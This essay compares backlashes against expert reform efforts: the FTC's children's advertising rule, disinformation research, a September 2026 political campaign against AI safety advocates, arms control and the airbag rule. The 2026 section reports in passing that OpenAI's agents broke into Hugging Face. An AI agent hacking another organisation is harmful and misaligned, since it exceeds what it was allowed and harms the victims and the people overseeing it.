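The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices competition and protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. In 1969 a team of young lawyers working for the car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader published a report on it. According to Astral Codex Ten's review of a history of Nader's movement (2023), the report accused FTC staff of "spectacular lassitude", absenteeism and incompetence, and the agency of colluding with big business. Congress responded by giving the agency more power.

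Nader's influence peaked when Jimmy Carter won the presidency in 1976. *The Folklore of Unfairness* (Herrine, 2021) recounts that Carter consulted Nader about who should run the FTC. Carter chose Michael Pertschuk, who had spent 14 years on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had helped write many of the consumer laws. Time's *Critics think he spreads himself too thin* reported that Nader had "salted the Government with allies and former colleagues".

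Nader wrote in *When Consumer 'Outsiders' Become 'Insiders'* that these officials deserved stricter judgement than others because of what they knew and had stood for. He did not treat them as his agents, and he publicly criticised one of them, Joan Claybrook, over delays to a car-safety standard. He also surveyed 60 former public interest advocates in senior government posts. Of the 28 who replied, 74 per cent had set no conditions before taking the job. Among those, 41 per cent said that their superiors had reversed a major decision of theirs, compared with 14 per cent of those who had set conditions. The 14 per cent probably represents one person out of seven, so it is weak evidence that setting conditions helped. But the survey does show that many of the advocates were losing arguments inside the administration, however powerful their opponents thought they were.

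### The rule on children's advertising

The agency was already preparing many consumer rules when Pertschuk took over. Herrine counts at least 17 by 1977, and Congress kept asking why the commissioners were not moving faster. But the most famous rule was Pertschuk's own project.

Three advocacy groups had asked the FTC to restrict television advertising to children, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration had urged it to act on sugar and tooth decay. Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, sets out what the agency proposed in April 1978:

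- a ban on all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand its purpose, which the staff first took to mean under eight;
- a ban on advertising the foods worst for teeth to audiences with a significant share of older children, up to the age of 11;
- a requirement that advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health or nutrition messages to balance their advertisements to older children.

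The legal basis was "unfairness". The FTC usually acted against deception, which required it to show that an advertisement was likely to mislead people. Now it wanted to restrict advertisements that might be truthful, on the grounds that small children could not understand that someone was selling to them.

On 1 March 1978, after the staff had published their ideas but before the formal proposal, the Washington Post, which was normally friendly to the FTC, called the plan a "preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". In his lecture *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), Pertschuk recalls an advertising lobbyist telling him with delight that the attack had come "not from our guys but from their guy".

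The proposal also had a serious practical flaw. In early 1980, Gellhorn's article *The Wages of Zealotry* pointed out that children did more than 90 per cent of their viewing outside the weekend hours set aside for children's programmes. A ban limited to those hours would have missed most of the advertising they saw, while a ban on all the programmes they watched would have covered much of television.

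Pertschuk's openness about his views made matters worse. He said in speeches that advertising to children was "inherently unfair", though he would have to decide that question as chairman. A trial judge disqualified him for prejudging it. An appeals court reversed that ruling in December 1979 because the advertisers had not shown that his mind was unalterably closed. Another commissioner, Robert Pitofsky, had already stood aside because he had once been active in a group that now backed the rule. Both men had come from one side of the dispute. Advisers with that background can speak candidly, but officials who have to judge a case need to keep an open mind.

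### How the opposition spread

The industries affected by the children's rule reportedly raised $16 million to fight it. Their chief lobbyist, Tom Boggs, once told Pertschuk that he was about to meet representatives of 32 companies and associations. The FTC's team for dealing with Congress had six members, including Pertschuk and a student intern.

Other businesses used the opportunity to take their complaints about the FTC to Congress. In the autumn of 1979 a Senate committee spent seven days hearing mainly from companies and trade associations. Insurers wanted the FTC to stop studying them. Funeral directors wanted to block a rule requiring them to list their prices, and the fruit cooperative Sunkist wanted Congress to end a monopoly case against it. By Pertschuk's account, for almost every major FTC action that had alarmed an industry, at least one committee or chamber voted to stop it.

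At this point, lobbying became a backlash. The companies had few interests in common, but they could all describe the FTC as unelected zealots, and each gained when Congress weakened the whole agency. Around the start of May 1980, Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly shut down.

The final law was milder than many opponents wanted, because Carter met its negotiators on 24 April and threatened a veto. U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* (1980) and Pertschuk's lecture give the terms:

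| Target | Outcome in 1980 |
|---|---|
| Children's advertising | The FTC could no longer make the rule on grounds of unfairness, only deception |
| Other advertising | It could not start any new rule based on unfairness for about three years |
| Insurance | It could study the industry only if a majority of a congressional commerce committee asked |
| Product standards | It could not use its main rule-making power to regulate how industries set them |
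| Funeral prices | Work on the rule continued |
| Sunkist | The monopoly case continued |
| Future rules | The two houses of Congress together could veto any of them |

In 1981 the FTC's staff advised dropping the children's rule, saying that advertising to young children was a legitimate concern but that they had found no workable remedy. Pertschuk hints that they reached this conclusion because they knew what Congress wanted. Political pressure may well have discouraged them from looking harder, but Gellhorn had described the same difficulty a year earlier. Beales notes that more than a decade then passed before Congress was willing to reauthorise the agency.

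### Pertschuk's own explanation

Pertschuk blames himself for much of what happened. He had believed in a public mandate that he later called illusory, and his years as a powerful Senate aide had left him feeling safe. He had not noticed how many liberals on his old committee had died, retired or lost elections. He expected most members of Congress to avoid siding with "junk food" advertisers against children, and he once vowed that they would have to break his arm before he gave up the rule.

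Pertschuk also neglected the people who controlled his budget. He took almost a year to visit Joseph Early, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House subcommittee that funded the FTC. By then Early had heard about the agency from its opponents. At a hearing in March 1979, Early asked what the FTC had ever done for the citizens of Worcester, his home city, and walked out while Pertschuk struggled to answer.

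Pertschuk's staff then searched three days of the Worcester newspaper and found 15 advertisements that showed benefits from FTC action, such as discounts on Levi's jeans, which the company had previously prevented by fixing retail prices. Pertschuk wrote Early a long letter explaining these benefits. A year later Early praised the agency, although Pertschuk had not changed the policies that produced the discounts.

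Pertschuk's subtlest explanation concerns what he calls the symbols of the debate. The car industry had long blamed crashes on bad drivers, until Nader turned attention to the design of the cars. Pertschuk hoped to win in the same way by presenting his rule as a defence of the family against advertisers, but his opponents said it attacked the family by letting officials take over the job of parents. He thought he could not win once people saw the rule that way.

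### Overreach or business power?

Critics at the time put most of the blame on the regulators. Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, compared Pertschuk to a "true believer" leading his followers into battle. Gellhorn noted that the agencies for workplace safety and product safety had faced the same change in public mood and survived largely intact. He thought the FTC would still have suffered serious damage, but less of it, if it had not proposed the children's rule. Beales, who ran consumer protection at the FTC when he wrote, also says skilled lobbying alone cannot explain so large a reaction.

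Herrine, in *Historicizing Consumer Protection*, calls this a morality tale invented by people who wanted a weaker agency. Congress had pushed for action on children's advertising, and earlier efforts to regulate it had met with resistance but no backlash. He thinks 1978 was different because businesses ran a united and well-funded campaign at a time of high inflation and a weak economy. He adds that the Post did not disclose that its parent company owned television stations, which depended on advertising. The complaint is fair, but the Post defended the FTC in late 1979. Either its commercial interests did not control its opinions, or they mattered only when advertising was at stake.

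The funeral rule is the best test of the two accounts. By 1979 the FTC had cut it back to little more than requirements for honesty and an itemised price list, yet the House voted about two to one to kill it. One congressman told Pertschuk that members were giving the vote to a colleague, Marty Russo, as a "going away present" when he moved to another committee. A liberal who usually supported the FTC said he could not help because his campaign treasurer was a funeral director. These stories come from the losing side, but they are specific, and the votes they describe are hard to explain as a reaction to overreach.

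Pertschuk also points out that none of the industry witnesses in the Senate hearings criticised a rule that the FTC had finished and put into effect. This defence is weaker than it sounds because in December 1979 an appeals court struck down the first rule the agency issued under its expanded powers, which covered vocational schools, and found numerous errors in it.

So business had the motive and the means to attack the FTC, and the children's rule gave it much of the opportunity. There is little evidence that the wider public revolted, although parents protective of their own authority did object to the children's rule, according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Senator John Danforth said he heard complaints about the FTC everywhere he went in Missouri, but he was hearing them at business lunches. Pertschuk cites polls in which a large majority of Americans worried about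 business's influence on government.

The FTC recovered some ground when its allies campaigned on that worry. Trade unions and organisations of older people formed a coalition, nearly a hundred newspapers criticised Congress, and the television programme 60 Minutes showed senators and congressmen championing one industry after another. Nader joined in, sometimes unfairly. He linked Senator Wendell Ford's opposition to the FTC's work on product standards with a fatal fire in Kentucky, and Pertschuk felt obliged to say publicly that the link was unjust. Ford was convinced that Pertschuk controlled everything Nader said. People outside a network easily overestimate how well its members coordinate. Ford's mistake may even have helped the FTC by making him fear influence that Pertschuk did not have.

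The funeral rule survived, took effect in 1984 and still applies. Pertschuk says it was easier to defend than the children's rule because anyone could understand it, older people cared about it, and its opponents were a small industry that the main business groups did not support.

### The fight over disinformation

Experts on online disinformation suffered a faster and more complete defeat between 2022 and 2025. They included academics who tracked false rumours about elections and vaccines, staff at social media companies, and officials who watched for foreign propaganda. Many knew each other and wanted platforms to act against falsehoods they thought dangerous.

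In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board led by Nina Jankowicz, a researcher who had written about Russian propaganda. The department said the board would only coordinate existing work and would have no power over what Americans said. But its name suggested otherwise, and officials had explained the board badly. Republicans called it a "Ministry of Truth", and Jankowicz received heavy personal abuse. Within three weeks the department suspended the board and she resigned. The department abolished the board that August.

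Opponents then turned to the universities. During the 2020 election, a project run by researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and other organisations had reported misleading posts to the platforms, which took action on about 35 per cent of them by the researchers' count. The researchers had also collected 22 million Twitter posts about election rumours for study, and critics later wrongly claimed that the project had censored that many. House Republicans issued subpoenas and activists sued. In 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the project's leaders, lost most of its staff, although Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre under pressure.

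Work on misinformation and foreign influence lost government support despite a victory in court. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over the Biden administration's alleged pressure on platforms to censor users, because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials' actions caused their injuries. The court did not decide whether such pressure was lawful. That December, Congress let the mandate of the State Department's centre against foreign propaganda expire. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the centre's successor, disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and cancelled many grants for misinformation research.

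The critics had a legitimate complaint, because officials had pressured private companies over lawful speech and platforms had suppressed some claims that deserved discussion. Until it changed its policy in 2021, for example, Facebook removed posts saying that the Covid-19 virus was man-made. Requiring officials to publish their requests to platforms would have addressed much of this. Opponents went much further and closed programmes that dealt with foreign governments' propaganda and had little to do with Americans' posts.

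Public support did little to protect the experts. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 55 per cent of Americans said that the government should restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom of information. Most of them had no particular attachment to the institutions doing this work, and few were likely to vote on the issue. The experts also had few allies like the unions and older people who defended the FTC.

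### The campaign of September 2026

The AI safety community met its most organised opposition yet in September 2026, after events over a few weeks had given its cause an unusual boost. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned after three years as a researcher at Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Two days later, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and said the company had no plan yet.

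A few days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve AI's abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably.

The Trump administration did not. Scribner (2026) collected its statements from the following days in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI chief but still advised him, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

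The following week, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families"; the mention of shrimp refers to some members' interest in animal welfare. The memo named Amodei as one of the people who had built the movement, although he has said that he is not a member. It also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying any of them to him.

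The memo fits SoRelle's idea of backlash as a defence of status. Its message was that strange and powerful people looked down on ordinary Americans, a claim that has no bearing on whether an AI system can escape human control. The administration also had policy reasons. According to Forlini, it feared falling behind China and worried that a slowdown could hurt the stock market.

Judged by its leaders' aims, this campaign was a backlash. Officials sometimes argued that a slower pace was unwise or impossible to enforce, but much of the campaign tried to make anyone connected with effective altruism look un-American, including people who had not proposed a slower pace. It mainly targeted company leaders and activists rather than officials, but it could still keep safety experts out of government, because few ministers want to defend an appointee whom the president's allies have called a cultist.

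### Who organised whom?

Two investigations accused opposite sides of coordination. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026), who runs a watchdog group critical of AI companies, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine predated Coxon's resignation, but each spiked straight after it.

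Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or industry-backed political groups. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political group it helps fund. Johnston also found that some commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

The analysis shows that people linked to the industry were prominent in the campaign, but not how much of the hostility came from them. Searching for particular attacks and then for the accounts that repeat them picks out the most persistent critics, who are more likely than casual users to have a professional interest. The spike in posts does not prove coordination, because opponents who had never spoken to each other would all have reacted to the same news. A fair comparison would apply the same method to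 the accounts that spread Coxon's warning, and would probably find many with ties to AI safety organisations.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, alleges a "premeditated effort" to exploit the Hugging Face breach, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise the letter. Wang links them to effective altruism through past jobs, donors, political donations and accounts on the movement's web forum.

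Some of these links are substantial. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at an effective altruism conference and been a director of a grant-making charity that received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. Others are very weak. Wang faults Steven Adler, another Guidelight leader, for giving money to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic supports. Wang also notes that a Democratic congressman introduced an AI safety bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and that Anthropic ranks high on the list of his campaign contributors. But such lists generally include donations by a company's employees, and politicians often keep a draft bill ready for the right moment.

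| | Johnston: the industry drove the attack | Wang: effective altruists drove the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | Busy accounts belong to industry groups and their allies | Organisers have worked with or taken money from effective altruists |
| Timing | Attacks spiked after the resignation | Bills and the letter followed the breach within days |
| Best evidence of planning | The White House memo, which Axios obtained | Two non-profits' help with the letter |
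| What is missing | Instructions or payments behind the posts | Any sign that someone planned the campaign before the breach |

Both sides did some organising, as is normal in politics. Wang claims much more with the word "premeditated", but effective altruists did not cause OpenAI's agents to hack another company. The memo is better evidence of a deliberate strategy, but it appeared a week after the first official attacks, so it cannot explain how they began.

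### A public backlash or an elite campaign?

The available polls suggest that people have become more worried about AI and more willing to regulate it, the opposite of what we would expect if the public had turned against AI safety. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and says that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began. Johnston cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that AI gained more importance for the public in one week than in the whole previous year.

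These figures do not show how highly respondents prioritise AI. Someone who sees a "moderate risk" may still rank AI far below prices or health care, as most Americans did in 2025. People who fear AI do not necessarily approve of effective altruists either, and many respondents had probably never heard of them. Nobody can tell whether the campaign increased public concern, because Coxon's warning and Amodei's essay were reaching people at the same time.

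The evidence points to a campaign led by politicians and people in the industry, with some support from independent commentators. It extended beyond Republicans. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous, though an AI investor is not representative of the public.

That should comfort people in AI safety only a little. The House voted to kill the funeral rule before most voters had heard of it, and the disinformation researchers lost their institutions while most Americans supported restrictions on false information. Elites can destroy a programme if its supporters do not notice or do not care enough to punish them. But the polls do suggest that opponents of AI regulation will find it harder to keep winning if it becomes an important election issue.

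### Does seeking influence invite resistance?

Some members of the AI safety community think it helped to provoke its own opponents. Richard Ngo, who had worked as a researcher at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argued this in a 2024 LessWrong essay. He called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, and sometimes wants to keep research or models secret.

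Ngo accepted that nobody can achieve much without some power, but argued that outsiders cannot read motives and so respond to what they see. Societies have learned to resist groups, including sincere ones, that accumulate power while promising to use it well. He thought that AI safety had done more to accumulate power than most advocacy movements, partly because its members feel such urgency. He recommended more work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much power through AI, and caring more about whether people are competent than whether they share the community's beliefs.

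Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, warns that safety advocates who try to build a mass movement with money from a few donors will look as if they are faking public support, and may lose control of the movement if it succeeds. Wang's article makes essentially the accusation he feared. Leicht's advice is hard to combine with Ngo's, because informing the public on a large scale costs money, and most of the available money comes from those few donors.

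One reply is that any effective regulation would provoke resistance. The funeral directors fought the FTC because customers who could compare prices would pay less, not because Nader's friends worked there. Leading the Future began in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives who had a great deal to lose from strict AI laws. They would have had the same reason to spend it if every safety expert in government had been a career civil servant with no ties to effective altruism. To avoid all resistance, a community of experts would have to give up any policy that cost a powerful company money.

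Holding back would also have a drawback, because the companies would go on lobbying. Ngo's claim that the community seeks power more than other movements do is an impression too, since nobody has compared its hiring and fundraising with those of, say, environmental groups at a similar stage.

But the reply does not explain the form the resistance took. Companies that expect to lose money will lobby anyway, but they need an argument that persuades people with nothing at stake. Pertschuk's opponents accused the FTC of acting as a nanny. The White House memo cited shared funders, family ties and a philosophy that few Americans know. A community that hires widely and discloses its connections early would give its opponents fewer arguments of this kind, with little change to its policies.

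The community could also choose its first fights more carefully. A rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents resembles the funeral rule, because anyone can understand it and a company looks bad opposing it. A demand to halt AI development resembles the children's rule in ambition, and would unite every company it threatened in opposition. If the danger is as great as some in the community believe, reporting rules will not be enough and the community will have to ask for more. It would then need allies outside its own network willing to defend the policy, just as retired people helped the FTC by writing to Congress about funeral prices.

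## What outlasts the experts: arms control and car safety

Allies can save a rule in one political fight, but a policy also has to survive the years after its authors leave office. Entrenchment is the degree to which a policy or institution survives the departure of the people who created it, and it depends heavily on the form that the policy takes. In the United States the main forms run roughly from weakest to strongest:

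| What carries the policy | What it takes to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | A resignation, a dismissal or an election | President Carter's consumer advocates left office in January 1981 |
| Executive orders and other presidential decisions | A decision by the next president, or the same one | President Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in 1973 |
| Agency rules | A new round of rule-making, with public comment and reasons that a court can examine | The repeal of a car-safety rule in 1981 failed in court |
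| Treaties | Notice from the president, if the treaty allows withdrawal | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in 2002 |
| Statutes | A vote of both houses of Congress and the president's signature | Civilian control of atomic energy dates from 1946 |
| Industry practice | A reason for companies to give up equipment and customers they already have | Carmakers were selling airbags before the law required them |
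| Habits of thought | A shock, or a new generation | Many strategists still believe that missile defences can fuel an arms race |

Treaties rank lower than most people would expect, because presidents have withdrawn from them without asking Congress. The ranking is not strict, because Congress can leave a statute in place but refuse to fund it, and a habit of thought doesn't constrain people who don't share it.

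### When durability helps

Lasting a long time doesn't make a mistaken policy any better. China kept its one-child policy for 35 years, and the people it harmed would have been better off with a weaker policy.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a policy does one unit of good a year if its authors are right and one unit of harm a year if they are wrong. If politicians have a 25 per cent chance of ending it each year, it will last four years on average. If the chance is 5 per cent, it will last twenty. The expected total benefit is then:

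| How hard it is to end the policy | 70% chance that it is right | 40% chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 years) | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Hard (20 years) | 8.0 | −4.0 |
| Hard if it is right, easy if it is wrong | 12.8 | 5.6 |

Making every policy harder to end multiplies its effect by five, whether that effect is good or bad. Protecting only the good policies would be much better, and would make even a policy that is probably wrong worth trying. No institution can sort policies this well, but a system that makes officials give reasons for a repeal should come closer than one that lets them repeal any policy or none.

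### The atomic scientists

The scientists who built the atomic bomb won their most durable victory within a year of the war's end. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. Scientists from the wartime laboratories went to Washington to lobby against it, and Issues in Science and Technology credits their new Federation of Atomic Scientists with some early success in persuading lawmakers to support a civilian system. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge. Civilian agencies still run American nuclear research and regulate nuclear power.

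The same law also entrenched secrecy by classifying whole categories of nuclear information by default. Leo Szilard, one of the scientists, had urged physicists before the war to withhold their findings on fission, but the law went much further. The FBI and a congressional committee soon pursued members of the federation with selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies. Officials often refused to show the members' lawyers the evidence, on the grounds that it was secret. The scientists had helped create a lasting institution but could not control how later officials would use it.

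The scientists failed to bring the bomb under international control, which required Stalin's agreement, whereas their campaign in Congress had needed only a majority. In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that the United States place its production of atomic weapons under an international authority and that other countries agree not to make any. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to give up theirs first, and the talks ended without an agreement.

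Personal influence was just as fragile. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, later chaired the new commission's committee of scientific advisers. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled it. William Borden, a former congressional aide, had published an early book arguing that countries could fight and win a nuclear war. In 1953 he wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. In June 1954 the commission voted four to one to withhold Oppenheimer's security clearance, and he never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. The energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

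### How arms control reached government

The wider network of experts survived Oppenheimer's removal. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community largely created the idea of nuclear arms control, which then spread to the American government and later to the Soviet Union. The community included physicists from the wartime laboratories, as well as economists and mathematicians from RAND.

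Their theory, which took shape between about 1958 and 1960, aimed to make a surprise attack pointless by ensuring that each side could always strike back, rather than to abolish nuclear weapons. It implied that defending cities could be dangerous. Suppose a country thinks it must be able to land 100 warheads in retaliation. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of all incoming warheads, the country will need 200, and the rival may then feel threatened and build more. According to a historian whom Adler quotes, most senior military officers found such theories "odd".

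The ideas reached government by several routes. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer, was staff director of a secret 1957 study of civil defence, which convinced him that nothing could really protect Americans in a nuclear war. He then joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower brought into the White House after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In 1961 he became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Congress created an arms control agency the same year. A special issue of the journal Daedalus on arms control became a book, and its first printing of 20,000 copies sold out.

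Scientists testified in Congress against the missile defences that Presidents Johnson and Nixon planned. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured a defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke publicly on such matters opposed it. American scientists also put their case to Soviet colleagues at a conference in India in 1964 and in a joint study group that met for ten years.

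In 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited each country to two defensive sites, later cut to one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each.

Adler describes the community as several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. That counts against Mai'a Cross's hypothesis that more cohesive communities have more influence, although it is only one case. Being a loose alliance may have helped the community, since the government could not silence it by discrediting one leader.

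Nixon abolished the science advisory committee in 1973, less than a year after signing the treaty that many of its members had wanted. Some members had publicly opposed his missile defence and his plans for a supersonic airliner. The committee existed at the president's pleasure and could not stop him. In 1976 Congress established a new White House science office by statute, and it still exists.

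### Ideas or state interests?

The rival explanation for the ABM Treaty is that both governments wanted it for their own reasons and would have reached something similar without the experts. Adler himself lists several Soviet motives. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted recognition as an equal power, hoped for better relations with the West and needed the money for the civilian economy. They also knew that missiles carrying several warheads each were coming and would make a defence easier to overwhelm. Many American senators thought missile defence was expensive and unlikely to work.

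The timing fits both accounts. RAND analysts reported in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners showed no interest in technical arms control, and as late as 1967 the Soviet premier defended anti-missile systems as harmless. Soviet leaders had changed their minds by 1972, but in those years they had encountered both the American arguments and an American defence programme they could not easily match.

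State interests explain well why the two sides wanted arms limits, but less well why the strictest limits fell on defensive weapons, when cutting offensive missiles would also have saved money. That choice makes little sense without the experts' theory, and it is the best evidence that the experts mattered.

The treaty's end fits the interests account better. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the treaty ended the following June. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, but a judge dismissed the case. The Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier, so American leaders no longer worried much about provoking an arms race. *Hard Problems,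 Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian experts who worked together on nuclear security in the 1990s, notes that people often blame high-level politics and changing national interests for the failure of many of those projects too.

The treaty outlasted Nixon's science advisers by 29 years, but by the end it may have been doing little to limit missile defence. In 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site, though they were in places the treaty had prohibited. Cost and technical difficulty had probably restrained missile defence as much as the treaty had. The idea behind the treaty has outlasted it, since Russia and China still object that American defences threaten their ability to retaliate.

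### Joan Claybrook and the 1977 rule

Car safety experts left behind an agency rule, which proved harder to remove than a treaty. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new American cars, estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019.

The most disputed standard, number 208, concerned automatic crash protection: airbags or seat belts that protect people without any action by them. NHTSA first proposed it in 1969 because most people did not buckle up. Some cars then came with a device that stopped the engine from starting until the belts were fastened, and drivers hated it so much that Congress banned any rule requiring the device. In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, found automatic protection feasible and affordable but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to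 resist.

The following year Carter put Joan Claybrook in charge of NHTSA. She had run Congress Watch, one of Ralph Nader's lobbying groups, and Time remarked that her appointment seemed "hard to believe". In June 1977 the new transportation secretary, Brock Adams, reinstated the requirement, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year and covering all cars by 1984. NHTSA estimated that automatic protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

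Nader was furious about the delay. In a column titled *Portrait of a Citizen Activist Turned Bureaucrat*, he accused Claybrook of becoming "bureaucratic putty" and said she should resign. He was complaining of absorption, where an official who took office to change an institution ends up defending its compromises. By his account, Claybrook could hire or fire only ten of the agency's more than 800 employees. Adams's staff had refused to let her hire an investigator or hold monthly news conferences. She had recommended that all cars comply during the 1981 and 1982 model years, but when Adams overruled her, she publicly supported his decision.

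Nader feared that someone with her reputation would make bad decisions look respectable. He also warned that she and Adams would probably both be out of office by the first deadline.

Nader was right about the deadline. If Adams had accepted Claybrook's dates, carmakers would have been selling some of the new equipment before Carter lost the 1980 election, and a repeal would have saved them much less money. But Nader was probably wrong that she could achieve little by staying. Her agency kept collecting evidence. In July 1980 it reported that experience with thousands of cars on the road had confirmed its estimates of the benefits, and that report was still on file after she left.

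### The repeal and the Supreme Court

The Reagan administration took office in January 1981, when American carmakers were in serious financial trouble. NHTSA delayed the rule in April and repealed it in October, arguing that the industry's plans had changed. In 1977 the agency had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, but carmakers now planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Drivers could detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency no longer thought that the benefits justified a cost of about $1 billion.

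Insurance companies, which would pay fewer claims if fewer people were hurt, sued the agency, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in June 1983. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, just as it must for making one. Carmakers had wanted the Court to treat a repeal as leniently as a decision never to regulate. White refused because a repeal reverses the agency's earlier judgement about how best to carry out the law.

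The Court then relied mainly on the written record. NHTSA had found in 1977 that airbags were effective and worth their cost, and in October 1981, the month of the repeal, it wrote in its analysis that it had no basis for changing that view. If detachable belts were useless, the obvious answer was to stop accepting them and require airbags, but the agency had not written one sentence about that option. Its lawyers offered reasons in court, but White held that judges could consider only the reasons the agency had given when it acted.

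The Court also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Surveys found that drivers who had them used belts at more than twice the usual rate. The agency could reasonably doubt that these drivers were typical, but it had overlooked that an automatic belt, which keeps working until someone detaches it, would protect people who forget to fasten an ordinary one.

All nine justices agreed about airbags, but four dissented about the belts. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the four that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules. This is a fair point about legitimacy, because voters had chosen Reagan partly to reduce regulation, and Claybrook's findings should not have bound him permanently. The majority did not bind him to them either, since they sent the matter back to the agency, which could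 still repeal the rule if it explained why.

The decision roughly matches the third row of the calculation above. A court cannot tell whether a policy is right, but officials can usually explain the repeal of a bad rule more easily than the repeal of a good one. This protection required three things, however. Somebody had to compile the evidence while the rule's supporters were in office, the law had to require officials to answer it, and someone with money had to sue. A national AI institute that publishes test results meets only the first condition unless a binding rule is based on those results.

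### From rule to ordinary equipment

Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's second transportation secretary, issued a new version of the rule in July 1984. It required automatic protection in 10 per cent of cars in the 1987 model year, rising to all cars by 1990. The requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws making people wear seat belts. Carmakers lobbied hard for such laws. Many states passed them, but not enough to cancel the rule.

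The clause may have saved more lives than the airbags. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, lap and shoulder belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats by 45 per cent, while airbags cut it by 11 per cent for drivers across all crashes. Only 14 per cent of drivers wore belts in 1983. On these figures, raising belt use to 70 per cent would reduce deaths by about 27 per cent, if belt wearers and non-wearers are otherwise at equal risk. Supporters of automatic protection had concentrated on technology because they doubted that Americans would ever wear belts.

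Companies then adopted airbags faster than the rule required. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, report that the three big American carmakers, led by Chrysler, sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. Buyers disliked the automatic belts, and the share who considered safety the most important feature rose from less than a tenth in the 1980s to about a third in the late 1990s. Most of the industry had stopped resisting by the time Congress required airbags in 1991, with full effect for cars from September 1997. Abeles and colleagues found that the cost had little effect on sales, and that the long struggle had produced worse value for money than other rules would have.

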